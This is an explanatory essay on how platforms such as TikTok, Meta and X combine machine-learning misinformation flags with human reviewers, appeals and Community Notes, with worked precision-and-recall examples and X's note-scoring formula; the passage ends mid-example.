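# Human review of automated misinformation flags

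## How a machine flag reaches a human reviewer

Social media platforms use machine-learning models to flag posts that may contain misinformation, and human reviewers check the flags. A reviewer can uphold a flag, overturn it, or keep it but change the category the model assigned, such as health or manipulated image. Fact-checking organisations and academic researchers use similar systems to check claims from news sites and political speeches. Some systems now also use a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write a short explanation of why the post looks false.

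Platforms first use a model to choose which posts people review, because there are too many to check by hand. In the European Union alone, TikTok removed 218,163 videos under its misinformation policy between July and December 2025, and it found 97.7% of them without waiting for a user report. Its partner fact-checking organisations reviewed 13,072 videos in the same half-year. Quelle and Bovet (2023) point out in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* that a professional can spend hours or days on a single claim.

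### One post, from score to stored decision

In a hypothetical case, a user uploads a photograph of a crowded hospital ward with the caption "Doctors confirm: garlic water cures measles in two days." The photograph is genuine, but it shows the aftermath of a flood in another country some years earlier.

A model processes a post's caption and image and returns a misinformation score of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform compares the score with a threshold and, if the threshold is 0.80, flags the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one piece of software that makes the prediction and another that selects deletion, demotion or human review. A platform can also set several thresholds. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes automatic removal where confidence is high and the violation is clear-cut, as with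 nudity, and human review for other potential violations. Judging misinformation usually requires context, so it tends to go to human reviewers.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of LLMs that work as content moderators, found every model it tested overconfident, so a score of 0.87 does not mean the flag has an 87% chance of being right.

Next the model adds a category, "health", and an explanation that no treatment cures measles in two days and no medical body has endorsed garlic water. Malek, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models for Automated Detection*, built a similar pipeline for COVID-19 claims. It flags a text, assigns a theme, and returns a refutation matched to that theme from a prepared list. Their prompt for detecting themes reached 82% accuracy in offline tests. In a design like this, assigning the wrong theme also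 produces the wrong refutation.

The flag can affect the post before a reviewer sees it. TikTok keeps potentially high-harm misinformation out of its For You feed, its main stream of recommended videos, during a fact-check. The post then waits in a queue. A platform may order this queue, as Meta does, by severity, speed of sharing and likelihood of a violation. If few people share the garlic post, it may wait a long time.

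Eventually a reviewer opens the flagged post. She might uphold the flag, overturn it, or move the post from "health" to "repurposed media" because of the old photograph. Overturning and recategorising are both corrections, but only overturning rejects the flag.

The platform stores the reviewer's decision and may both apply it to near-identical copies of the post and train the next version of the model on it. Reviewers at Meta mark which policy a post breaks, and Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes those marks as training data. TikTok also feeds moderators' decisions back into its models. If a reviewer carelessly upholds a wrong flag, her error can therefore affect later posts, because the model trains on it as though it were the right answer.

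### What the reviewer judges

A reviewer checking a flag may have to answer at least three different questions: whether the claim is false, whether a platform rule applies to the post, and which category fits the post. If the claim is about measles, for example, the reviewer can use evidence about the disease to answer only the first.

TikTok's fact-checking partners assess whether a claim is true, false or unsubstantiated, and the company's moderators use that assessment to apply its rules. The partners do not moderate content themselves, according to TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation*. TikTok removes only content that is both false and capable of causing harm. If the garlic post had promised relief from a sore throat, a fact-checker could have rated it false and a moderator could have correctly left it up, though TikTok would have kept it out of the For You feed. TikTok attributes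 1,589 of its EU removals in late 2025 to a fact-checking assessment, about an eighth of the number of videos that its partners checked. The others could have been accurate, impossible to confirm, or false but not harmful enough to remove.

Anyone who later counts these decisions has to know which question the reviewer answered. An entry marked "overturned" might mean that the model was wrong about the facts, or that it was right about them but the rule did not apply to the post.

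Choosing a category can also be difficult because the categories overlap. TikTok excludes several kinds of misinformation from the For You feed, including moderate-harm health claims, unfounded conspiracy theories, repurposed media, misrepresented authoritative sources and unverified claims about an emergency. Some of these name a subject and others name a technique, so a single post, such as the garlic post, can belong to two of them. Two reviewers could file it differently without either making a mistake, unless their instructions specify which category takes precedence. A suggested category on the screen may also bias their choice towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

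### Who the reviewers are

Professional fact-checkers work for news agencies or specialist organisations. TikTok partners with 13 of these organisations in Europe, all accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network. The fact-checkers may call sources, consult public data or authenticate a photograph. They see the videos that reach a queue set aside for them, which are a small part of what the models flag, and any others they find on their own.

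Paid moderators handle far more posts. A platform employs or contracts them to apply its rules, and they can pass hard cases to others. Meta's *How review teams work* describes individual queues with escalation to subject specialists. At TikTok, the moderators who handle misinformation have extra training and a repository of claims that fact-checkers have already examined. A moderator can look up the earlier verdict there if the garlic cure has circulated before, or send the claim to a fact-checker if it is new.

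Volunteer raters are ordinary users who write notes adding context to other people's posts and rate each other's notes. X and Meta both run such systems, called Community Notes, and Tubefilter (2025) reported that TikTok was introducing its own version. Volunteers have no assigned queue and choose which posts to work on. LLMs can also rate the notes, but *No Note Is an Island* (2026) found that their quality ratings agreed only weakly with people's, and warned against thresholds that accept notes automatically.

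Much of the experimental evidence on human review comes from crowdworkers, people whom researchers recruit online and pay for short tasks, so it needs careful interpretation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each, with a limit of five minutes per claim. The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true or false, but people in trial sessions often read the evidence and ignored the machine's verdict and explanation. The researchers therefore replaced the question with a choice between "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research". That choice is close to a moderator's choice between upholding a flag and escalating it, but the crowdworkers had no platform rulebook to apply and lacked the experience of a moderator who has seen the same rumour fifty times.

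### The queue of 600 flags

Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 posts in a day, that 500 of them are misinformation, and that its model flags 600.

| | Misinformation | Not misinformation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,300 | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The columns depend on a reference label for every post, which is the answer that whoever scores the model treats as correct. We can assume these labels are correct in an invented example, but in a real study a person has to supply them and can make mistakes.

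Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 400 of 600, or 67%. Recall, the share of all misinformation that the model flags, is 400 of 500, or 80%. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the model sorts correctly, is 97%, but this is not very informative because a model that flagged nothing would score 95%. Recall is also misleading on its own. *Safety-Flag* points out that a test set with only harmful posts rewards a model that flags everything. On this platform, such a model would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

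Moving the threshold improves either precision or recall and worsens the other. Suppose a lower threshold adds 500 flags, of which 50 are correct. Recall rises to 90%, precision falls to 41%, and reviewers have 1,100 posts to read instead of 600.

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed flags that reviewers reject. A perfect reviewer of the original queue of 600 flags would reject the 200 wrong ones, for an overturn rate of 33%. However, a 33% overturn rate does not show that a reviewer is accurate. A reviewer who rejected 200 flags at random would have the same rate, but would reject about 133 right flags and leave about 133 wrong ones standing. Precision would stay at 67% and recall would drop to 53%.

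The meaning of a published percentage also depends on which removals it covers. In the EU, TikTok reversed 45,307 of 62,111 appealed misinformation removals in the second half of 2025, or 72.9%. In reply to criticism of its moderation, TikTok (2026) wrote that it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide from October to December 2025. These figures are compatible, but neither is the overturn rate of the model's flags. The first covers only removals that a creator contested, and the second covers removals under every rule, most of which have nothing to do with misinformation.

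Reviewing flags also can't catch misinformation that the model missed, however skilled the reviewer. The perfect reviewer corrects all 200 wrong flags and raises precision to 100%, but recall stays at 80% because the 100 missed posts are among the 9,400 that never reach her. Those posts are also missing from any retraining data built from her decisions. To find them, the platform needs another route, such as user reports or TikTok's practice of sending widely viewed videos to moderators whether or not a model has flagged them. Researchers can also look for missed posts by sampling. For Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), professional fact-checkers labelled 500 posts per platform and country, drawn at random with more weight given to widely seen posts. On the invented platform, a simple random sample of 500 unflagged posts would include about five of the missed ones.

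### From a score to a paragraph of prose

For most of the history of automated fact-checking, reviewers saw little besides the output itself. Some systems highlighted the words that contributed most to a prediction, but Quelle and Bovet noted in 2023 that relatively few explained their verdicts. With highlighting, a reviewer of the garlic post might see a score of 0.87 and the words "cures measles" in yellow, but she would still have to work out why the claim was false.

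An LLM can write that argument for the reviewer. Quelle and Bovet built a system on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that searched Google for up to three rounds, with ten results a round, and then returned a verdict, a reason and the websites it relied on. In Warren and colleagues' study, crowdworkers saw a verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could click to open. In most conditions, they also saw a written explanation. LLMs can also do smaller parts of the job. TikTok uses them to extract the specific claims in a video so that moderators can assess those directly, and *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that highlight the policy clauses relevant to a post.

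This plausibly saves time, but the reviewer now has to check whether the explanation is accurate about its evidence and about what drove the model's prediction. The prose sounds equally assured either way. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which the fluency of LLM text led people to accept wrong outputs. Accepting a machine's wrong output is called over-reliance, and a persuasive explanation on one of the 200 wrong flags is an obvious way to produce it.

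### Three views of the division of labour

In one approach, the model finds posts and human reviewers decide what to do with them, because, according to Meta, reviewers tend to make better decisions than technology in ambiguous cases. In another, models decide and people rate the results or hear appeals. This fits TikTok's claim that LLMs can moderate with more precision, consistency and speed than human moderators. The third approach, called routing, sends people only the posts the model is uncertain about. *Safety-Flag* found that routing helps only to the extent that low confidence identifies the model's errors.

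Five questions divide these views:

1. How accurate are the flags, including on the posts that no reviewer sees?
2. Do reviewers catch the flags that are wrong?
3. Do reviewers change categories consistently, so that their corrections are worth training on?
4. Are the explanations that LLMs write accurate?
5. Do those explanations lead reviewers to better decisions, or only to more agreement with the model?

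## The case for leaving the decision with human reviewers

There are three separate arguments for having human reviewers make the final decision on flagged posts. The first is that people understand context that models miss. The second is that a person can answer for a decision and hear an appeal. The third is that the public has to accept a verdict on a contested claim as fair, and accuracy alone isn't enough for that. If models became as good as people at recognising sarcasm, only the first argument would fail.

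### Context that models miss

A post can mislead through tone or insinuation without stating anything that a fact-checker could look up. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs understand such posts as well as people do. They compared four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 with 18 University of Bristol students who used X but were not professional moderators. Each student rated 60 posts from MuMiN, a dataset whose reference labels come from fact-checkers' verdicts. The students and the models answered the same questions about whether a post was misinformation, what its writer intended and how readers would react, and reported their confidence.

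The panel was 70.1% accurate at judging whether a post was misinformation, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, was 67.2% accurate. The results barely support the researchers' conclusion that people did better. Their detailed results give GPT-4 Turbo 72.1% when it was prompted to reason step by step, although their abstract gives 67.2% for the same set-up. They had also chosen the panel's members partly for their precision on these same labels.

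A more serious problem is that most of the posts were misinformation. The models' scores are consistent with a set of 61 posts, 44 of them misinformation. A rater who marked every post in that set as misinformation would have scored 72% and beaten the panel. The panel's precision was 72.5%, about what its members would have achieved by picking posts at random. This part of the study shows little about whether people or models are better at spotting misinformation.

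The argument from context depends more on the other questions. Those questions have no fact-checker's verdict, so the researchers used the panel's own answers as the reference label.

| Type of question | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the panel | GPT-3.5's agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| How users will engage with the post | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| Social and group dynamics | 45.9% | 13.9% |
| Accuracy, logic and credibility of the content | 41.4% | 20.9% |
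| Patterns of behaviour, such as signs of a bot | 31.1% | 21.9% |
| Personal reaction | 24.0% | 19.7% |
| Perception and intent, including sarcasm | 23.8% | 11.1% |

Individual students agreed with the panel on perception and intent about 60% of the time, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4 Turbo. The gap is large, but the students had an advantage because each had helped form the panel's answer. An agreement rate of 60% also means a single reviewer would differ from her colleagues on about two posts in five. Wojtczak and colleagues accept that some disagreements between the models and the panel may not be errors.

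The models' confidence was least informative on the same kinds of question. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.72 for questions about content, 0.65 for engagement, and only 0.33 for intent, which was too weak to distinguish from chance in this sample. A platform therefore couldn't rely on low confidence to find posts whose intent these models had misjudged.

One of the study's examples is a sarcastic post that alluded to unproven allegations against a politician. Several students recognized the sarcasm as a hint at corruption and thought the post was misleading without credible evidence. The model treated it as ordinary political opinion and did not flag it. The researchers chose this example because the models did badly on it, so it shows a kind of error but not how common that error is. It is also an awkward example for leaving the decision with human reviewers, because reviewers who check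 only flagged posts would never have seen it.

Context also varies between countries. *Culturally Adaptive Explainable LLM Assessment for Multilingual Information Disorder* (Kianimoghadam Jouneghani, 2026) draws on earlier tests with InDor, a collection of 4,155 annotated news items in English, Farsi, Italian and Russian. In those tests, Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick agreed more with Farsi speakers than with Italian speakers about English-language news, and more with men than with women.

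He gives the hypothetical example of an Iranian article that blames the country's economic problems entirely on foreign sanctions. He expects a model to flag the article for citing no verified data. An Iranian reader might recognize a familiar tactic of blaming foreign governments to draw attention away from domestic policy. Asking for an official source would not help where the state controls the media, because that source may itself be propaganda.

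Kianimoghadam Jouneghani proposes to give the model examples that native speakers have annotated, and eventually to have experts correct its explanations. He has published a plan for a pilot on 200 Farsi and Italian items but no results. The plan leaves out articles that one annotator called problematic and another did not, which are probably the ones where cultural knowledge matters most. If he is right about the problem, a platform needs reviewers who know the country a post comes from, because a moderator who has never followed Iranian politics could miss the scapegoating as easily as a model.

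### A person who can answer for the decision

In the EU, a user who thinks a platform was wrong to remove her post has a right to complain. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to run an internal complaints system and give each complainant a reasoned decision. Under Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, suitably qualified employees must supervise these decisions, and a platform can't leave them entirely to software.

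Article 20(6) of the DSA applies only once somebody has complained, so it does not stop a platform from flagging, categorising and removing the garlic-water post without human involvement. It also does not clearly require a person to read each complaint. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that it does not require this in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They point out that Recital 58, in the act's preamble, describes complaint-handling systems, rather than individual complaints, as subject to human review. On their reading, a qualified employee could supervise the process without reading the complaint about the garlic-water post. They add that the DSA has almost no rules on the pay, training or qualifications of the people who do this work, beyond some reporting duties for the largest platforms.

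In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, upheld Meta's permanent ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account had posted threats against a journalist, so the case was not about misinformation, but the Board also used it to set out principles for appeals. It had received more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments.

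The Board calls an appeal "not effective" if the platform runs the same decision through the same automated process again. It wants users to be able to give written reasons and platforms to prioritise human review in edge cases, especially where one violation can lead to a user losing the whole account. These are guiding principles, not formal recommendations. The Board also wants platforms to use advances in AI to make reviews more accurate. It objects to repeating a decision without considering anything new, which a hurried human reviewer could also do.

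An appeal also depends on what the user can submit. The European Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, Meta has since made a binding commitment to add a text box and accept up to three files. A user whose post was wrongly removed could then tell the reviewer that it was satire, or attach the source of a photograph.

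Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an outside body under Article 21. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, writes that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Hughes runs the centre, so he has an interest in presenting the system as a success. The centre's decisions do not bind platforms, but platforms have to engage with it in good faith.

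Human involvement did not guarantee a good decision in the Instagram case. The journalist had to complain through people she knew at Meta. After her first complaint, Meta removed a post that insulted her, but it did not act on the posts that threatened her until a second review. The Oversight Board suggests that Meta may have failed to act earlier because it lacked specific guidance. The Board asks for a more detailed framework that still lets reviewers consider context, because reviewers can miss a threat when rules are very rigid, and very loose rules can lead two reviewers to opposite decisions on the same facts. Without such a framework, it is hard to hold reviewers to account, because nobody can say which rule they misapplied.

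### Legitimacy as well as accuracy

A correct verdict may have little effect if readers distrust whoever issued it. This is a particular problem for political claims, where a platform that labels a post false may appear to be taking a side. Defenders of human review argue that readers are more likely to accept a verdict if they know who reached it and can challenge it.

The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* provides evidence on part of this argument. Meta had asked which countries it should leave out if it extended Community Notes beyond the United States, and the Board neither endorsed nor opposed the extension. Meta publishes a volunteer's note only if enough contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, a rule meant to produce notes that people on different sides will accept.

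The Board cites research in which people trusted community notes more than fact-checkers' flags, and other research in which crowds judged claims less accurately than professional fact-checkers. A platform may therefore have to give up some accuracy to gain legitimacy, and it also gives up speed and coverage. One study of X found that only 8.3% of proposed notes were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another found that when somebody had proposed an accurate note on a misleading post, users never saw the note in 74% of cases. During the 2024 riots that followed the Southport attack in the UK, five accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, and only one of those posts received a note.

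Agreement between opposing groups can also be unfair. The Oversight Board warns that two groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, and could agree on a note that harms it. Community notes are also less accountable than fact-checkers' labels in one respect, even though people trust the notes more. Users can appeal against a label but currently not against a note, though Meta is considering letting them request more ratings.

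Fact-checkers who wrote to the Board mostly wanted both community notes and professional fact-checking. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, described the two as complementary, and the news agency Agence France-Presse suggested that fact-checkers could make the notes more accurate and relevant. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a "fast lane", in which a platform might approve certified fact-checkers' notes automatically or give their votes more weight. These organisations have a stake in the outcome, since Meta has paid fact-checkers for their work. But the volunteers who write notes on X also depend on fact-checking sites, which are among the sources they cite most often.

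All of this evidence compares some human judges with others, so it does not show that readers would reject a verdict because it came from a model, as the case against letting models decide would require. The Board comes closest to that question when it discusses X's decision to let AI systems write notes. It worries that these systems would reason in similar ways and crowd out minority views, and that somebody could tune one to appear neutral while favouring a particular narrative. Meta told the Board that it does not plan to allow AI note writers. A contributor may use AI to help write a note but must submit it under her own name, and Meta treats her as its author.

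### What fact-checkers need from a tool

If people are to make the decision, the tool has to give them something they can check. *Show Me the Work* (2025) reports interviews with professional fact-checkers and journalists about the explanations they need from automated tools. The researchers asked each person to describe a claim they had worked on recently and to go through the work step by step, including which tools they used and how well those tools worked. They also asked how fact-checkers explain their own decisions, since a tool that supports professional work may have to meet a similar standard.

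The researchers noticed that fact-checkers were sensitive to the confidence scores that AI tools display, so they asked how fact-checkers understood these scores and resolved the uncertainty. A fact-checker who sees 0.87 beside the garlic post cannot tell whether the model is unsure about the medicine, the photograph or the writer's intent, and she would need different evidence to settle each. If Wojtczak and colleagues are right that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy on intent, a single score could also mislead her about which part of the post to check.

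Griffin and Stallman argue on legal grounds for a similar requirement in a Verfassungsblog article. They say reviewers need to understand what triggered a flag, and the model should be able to learn from their answers. If a model mistakes a news report about terrorism for terrorist propaganda, for instance, the reviewer should be able to identify the features that distinguish the two, which a button marked "overturn" does not record.

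### When a signature adds only delay

The hardest objection to this view is that a platform can comply with a rule requiring human review and gain almost nothing from it. A moderator with a long queue and a strict quota may glance at each flag and approve it. On the hypothetical platform with 600 flags, such a reviewer would leave all 200 wrong flags in place. Review would also delay every decision. If the platform restricts posts while they wait, accurate ones lose their audience, and if it does not, false ones continue to spread. The platform might then tell a user that a person had reviewed her post, which would be true but misleading.

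Griffin and Stallman themselves stress this objection. They cite YouTube's removal of 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and argue that reviewing even the share that users appeal would overwhelm any realistic workforce. They also cite research on automation bias, people's tendency to defer to software, and expect reviewers with heavier workloads to approve more decisions without scrutiny. They do not think that a quick look at a user's post by a badly paid worker on another continent serves her dignity.

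The number of reviewers a platform needs depends on what they are supposed to do. TikTok received 62,111 EU appeals against misinformation removals in half a year. At five minutes each, these would take about 5,200 hours, or about six full-time reviewers over that period, though six people could hardly cover all the languages involved. At four hours each, which is still quick for a professional fact-check, they would take about 276 reviewers. A platform can easily afford a brief look at every appeal, but the objection is that such brief reviews are worthless.

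Defenders of human review can reply that this is a reason to give reviewers more time on fewer decisions. The Oversight Board would give priority to edge cases and to violations that cost users their accounts. Griffin and Stallman would let anyone who loses access to a platform appeal to a person and communicate properly with that person, except in cases such as spam. For routine decisions, they would have policy experts study representative samples and use the findings to correct the system. They would also assign experts to subjects that are especially sensitive at the time, such as political misinformation before a close election.

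This reply meets much of the objection, but it means a person no longer decides every case. Suppose experts carefully examine a random 60 of the day's 600 flags. They would expect to find about 20 of the 200 wrong ones, and their findings might help the platform make fewer mistakes the next day. The other 180 wrong flags would stand unless the users appealed, and a user who appealed would still need a reviewer with enough time to read what she wrote.

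## The case for letting models decide, with people rating or hearing appeals

If experts can carefully study only 60 of a day's 600 flags, the other 540 take effect without a careful human decision. Supporters of automation argue that for most posts, the alternative to a model's decision is a rushed human one or none at all, so a platform should let a model decide wherever it makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers it would replace. People would still write the rules, rate the model's output and hear appeals.

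Meta and X both use a version of this approach. At Meta, a model applies the company's rules to a post, and the user can appeal. On X, a model writes a note correcting a post, and volunteers decide whether the public sees it. X's system leaves much more of the decision with people and is much easier to study, because X releases its data on notes and ratings.

### Scale, speed and measured error

The number of posts that reviewers can read affects how much misinformation is missed, as well as cost. On the hypothetical platform with 10,000 posts a day, six or seven people could read the 600 flagged posts at five minutes each, but reading all 10,000 would take more than a hundred people. An LLM that is slower but more capable than the original model could read every post and might find some of the 100 pieces of misinformation that the original model didn't flag.

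Speed matters because posts often get most of their views early. Suppose the garlic-water post gets 80% of its views on its first day. A correction that arrives after 26 hours, the average delay in one study of X's volunteers, can appear in at most the remaining 20% of views.

A platform can also test a model more thoroughly than it can test a workforce. It can run the model on thousands of posts with reference labels before letting it decide anything, count its mistakes by policy and language, and keep human reviewers wherever the model does worse. This argument depends on measuring error, so it fails if nobody runs the tests or if the reference labels are wrong. Models also repeat their mistakes. One that misreads a slang term will probably misread it in every post, whereas a hundred reviewers are unlikely to all misread it.

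### Meta's move to AI enforcement

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram. This would happen "over the next few years", according to San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*. Meta would also rely less on moderators from outside companies such as Accenture and more on LLM-based tools, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

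In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it will move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently beaten its existing systems in all of its tests. Under this plan, people will still write policies, train and evaluate the models, and measure their performance. They will also make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account and reports to law enforcement. Meta doesn't promise that a person will decide appeals against the removal of a single post, only that users can still appeal.

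Meta reports early test results in three areas. One system stopped 5,000 phishing attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A third reduced user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. None of these tests covered misinformation. A fake login page is fraudulent whoever reads it, but judging whether a health claim is false can require evidence from outside the post, and recognizing satire can require knowing who wrote it.

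Meta seems to be moving quickly to replace human review with models. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company said it was beginning to deploy the systems it had been testing. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that LLMs had already replaced roughly half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises that report, including an estimate that the change would save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the motive and cites quality. The first job losses would mostly be at contractors whose contracts Meta does not renew, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

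### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's main evidence on quality is a company statement that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement, which is from November. It attributes the figures to "the latest tests", but the Financial Times had already reported both in June.

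Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that Meta has not said how it ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody outside the company has verified the results. The definition of a mistake makes a large difference. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 400 of the 500 pieces of misinformation on the hypothetical platform and wrongly remove 200 other posts. A system that finds 10% more violations would correctly remove 440.

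| | Human reviewers | AI, if only wrong removals are mistakes | AI, if missed violations are mistakes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 400 | 440 | 440 |
| Missed violations | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong removals | 200 | 174 | 201 |
| Precision | 67% | 72% | 69% |

If "mistakes" means only wrong removals, the system spares 26 users whose posts the reviewers would have wrongly taken down. If it also includes missed violations, the total falls by 13%, from 300 to 261, but only because the system finds more misinformation, and the number of wrong removals stays the same.

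The figures are also averages across Meta's content rules. If nine in ten mistakes concern scams, nudity and other matters besides misinformation, and the new systems reduce those by 20%, mistakes about misinformation could rise by half and the total would still be 13% lower. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but it would be consistent with Meta's figures.

It is also unclear which humans the systems outperformed. Meta says it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers supply the reference labels, the people who made more mistakes than the systems were presumably ordinary reviewers, and when the experts are wrong, any system or reviewer that disagrees with them is marked as mistaken.

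Meta published a baseline from before the 2026 change in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which gave global data on the precision of its enforcement for the first time. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to the passage that Social Media Today quotes, and Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 100 million wrong removals per 100 billion items. These are also Meta's own measurements, and again they cover all of its rules. But if Meta keeps publishing them by the same method, outsiders can at least see whether precision rises as AI takes over more of the work.

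### Employees, removed accounts and appeals

Meta employees who spoke anonymously to the Guardian in November 2026 gave a very different account. They said that AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They described "skeleton teams", some at half their former size. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed, Harrison Dupré reports. The employees also argued that because AI acts much faster than a person, each failure reaches more users, according to Infobae.

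These employees can describe kinds of failure that Meta's averages would hide, but they can't say how common those failures are. Both accounts could be right, because a system might make fewer mistakes overall but more in Farsi, for example, and a user whose post was wrongly removed might find it harder to reach anybody who could restore it.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship of movements concerned with gender, health and justice, recorded 81 account removals and severe restrictions in 2024 and 210 in 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations accounts*. In the first six months of 2026 it recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. The comparable figure for Meta in all of 2025 was 210, so the monthly rate of recorded incidents there rose almost fivefold.

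The rise is striking, but it is weak evidence about AI. Infobae notes that the figures cover only the incidents one organisation could document, and that they do not show that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. More groups may have reported their cases as Repro Uncensored became better known. The counts also don't separate misinformation from other grounds for removal. When the 2025 figures appeared, Meta denied that censorship was escalating. In November 2026 it called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy "baseless" and said that users can appeal.

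Whether appeals work is therefore central to this view, because they are where a person is supposed to catch the model's mistakes. Repro Uncensored knew of 296 cases where the user had appealed, and could document a response in 98 of them. It is not known whether a person wrote any of those responses. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, writes that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. This could be consistent with Meta's promise that people make the final decision on disabled accounts, if software rejects most appeals at an earlier stage.

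Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes from users in the EU, handled more than 4,600 cases about account bans on Meta's platforms in the year to March 2026, but Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100, according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*. Across all platforms, the centre could see the content in nearly 3,000 decisions, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. People mostly bring disputes when they think the platform got it wrong, so this figure is weak evidence of the platforms' overall error rate, but it suggests that outside reviewers would reverse many decisions if they had the content.

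### How a model writes a note on X

In July 2025 X announced a programme that lets outside developers connect AI note writers to Community Notes, and their notes appear in the public data from September. The sequence for the garlic-water post would run as follows:

1. Users who see the post request a note because they think it may be misleading.
2. When enough users have asked, X makes the post available to AI writers.
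3. A model searches for evidence, decides whether the post needs a note and, if so, writes a short correction with links to sources.
4. X labels the note as AI-written and shows it to volunteers, who rate it.
5. X displays the note under the post if volunteers with different viewpoints rate it helpful.

Users start this process, whereas in the earlier examples a classifier scored the post and sent it to a reviewer. The results on X are therefore evidence about whether a model can write corrections that people accept once other people have picked out the posts, but they don't measure the precision of machine flags.

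Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes in *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) that X has not published its criteria for admitting AI writers, the identities of their operators or the models they use. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) fully documents one AI writer, which Li and Bakker built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast, a model from xAI, searched the web and X for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It declined 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to see them as misleading and another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and the software checked each note's links, length and tone before submitting it.

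### How X scores a note

Volunteers can rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X's software converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. It then fits the following equation to all the ratings at once:

**predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)**

The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept measures how generous a volunteer is, so praise from someone who likes every note counts for less. The rater factor is the volunteer's position on a scale that the software infers from past ratings. Nobody enters the volunteers' politics, but in practice negative values go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive values with right-leaning ones. The note factor measures how strongly a note appeals to volunteers at one end of that scale. If right-leaning volunteers like a note and left-leaning volunteers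 dislike it, the product of the two factors raises the predicted rating for the first group and lowers it for the second.

A note's intercept is the approval left over after the software accounts for generous raters and shared viewpoints. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score and shows the note if the score passes a threshold.

In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.5, every rater intercept is 0 and the threshold is 0.35. Each left-leaning volunteer has a factor of −1, and each right-leaning volunteer has a factor of +1. Fifty volunteers rate each of two notes.

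| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning volunteers | 25, average rating 0.9 | 5, average rating 0.2 |
| Right-leaning volunteers | 25, average rating 0.9 | 45, average rating 1.0 |
| Simple average of all ratings | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Note factor | 0 | 0.4 |
| Note intercept | 0.4 | 0.1 |

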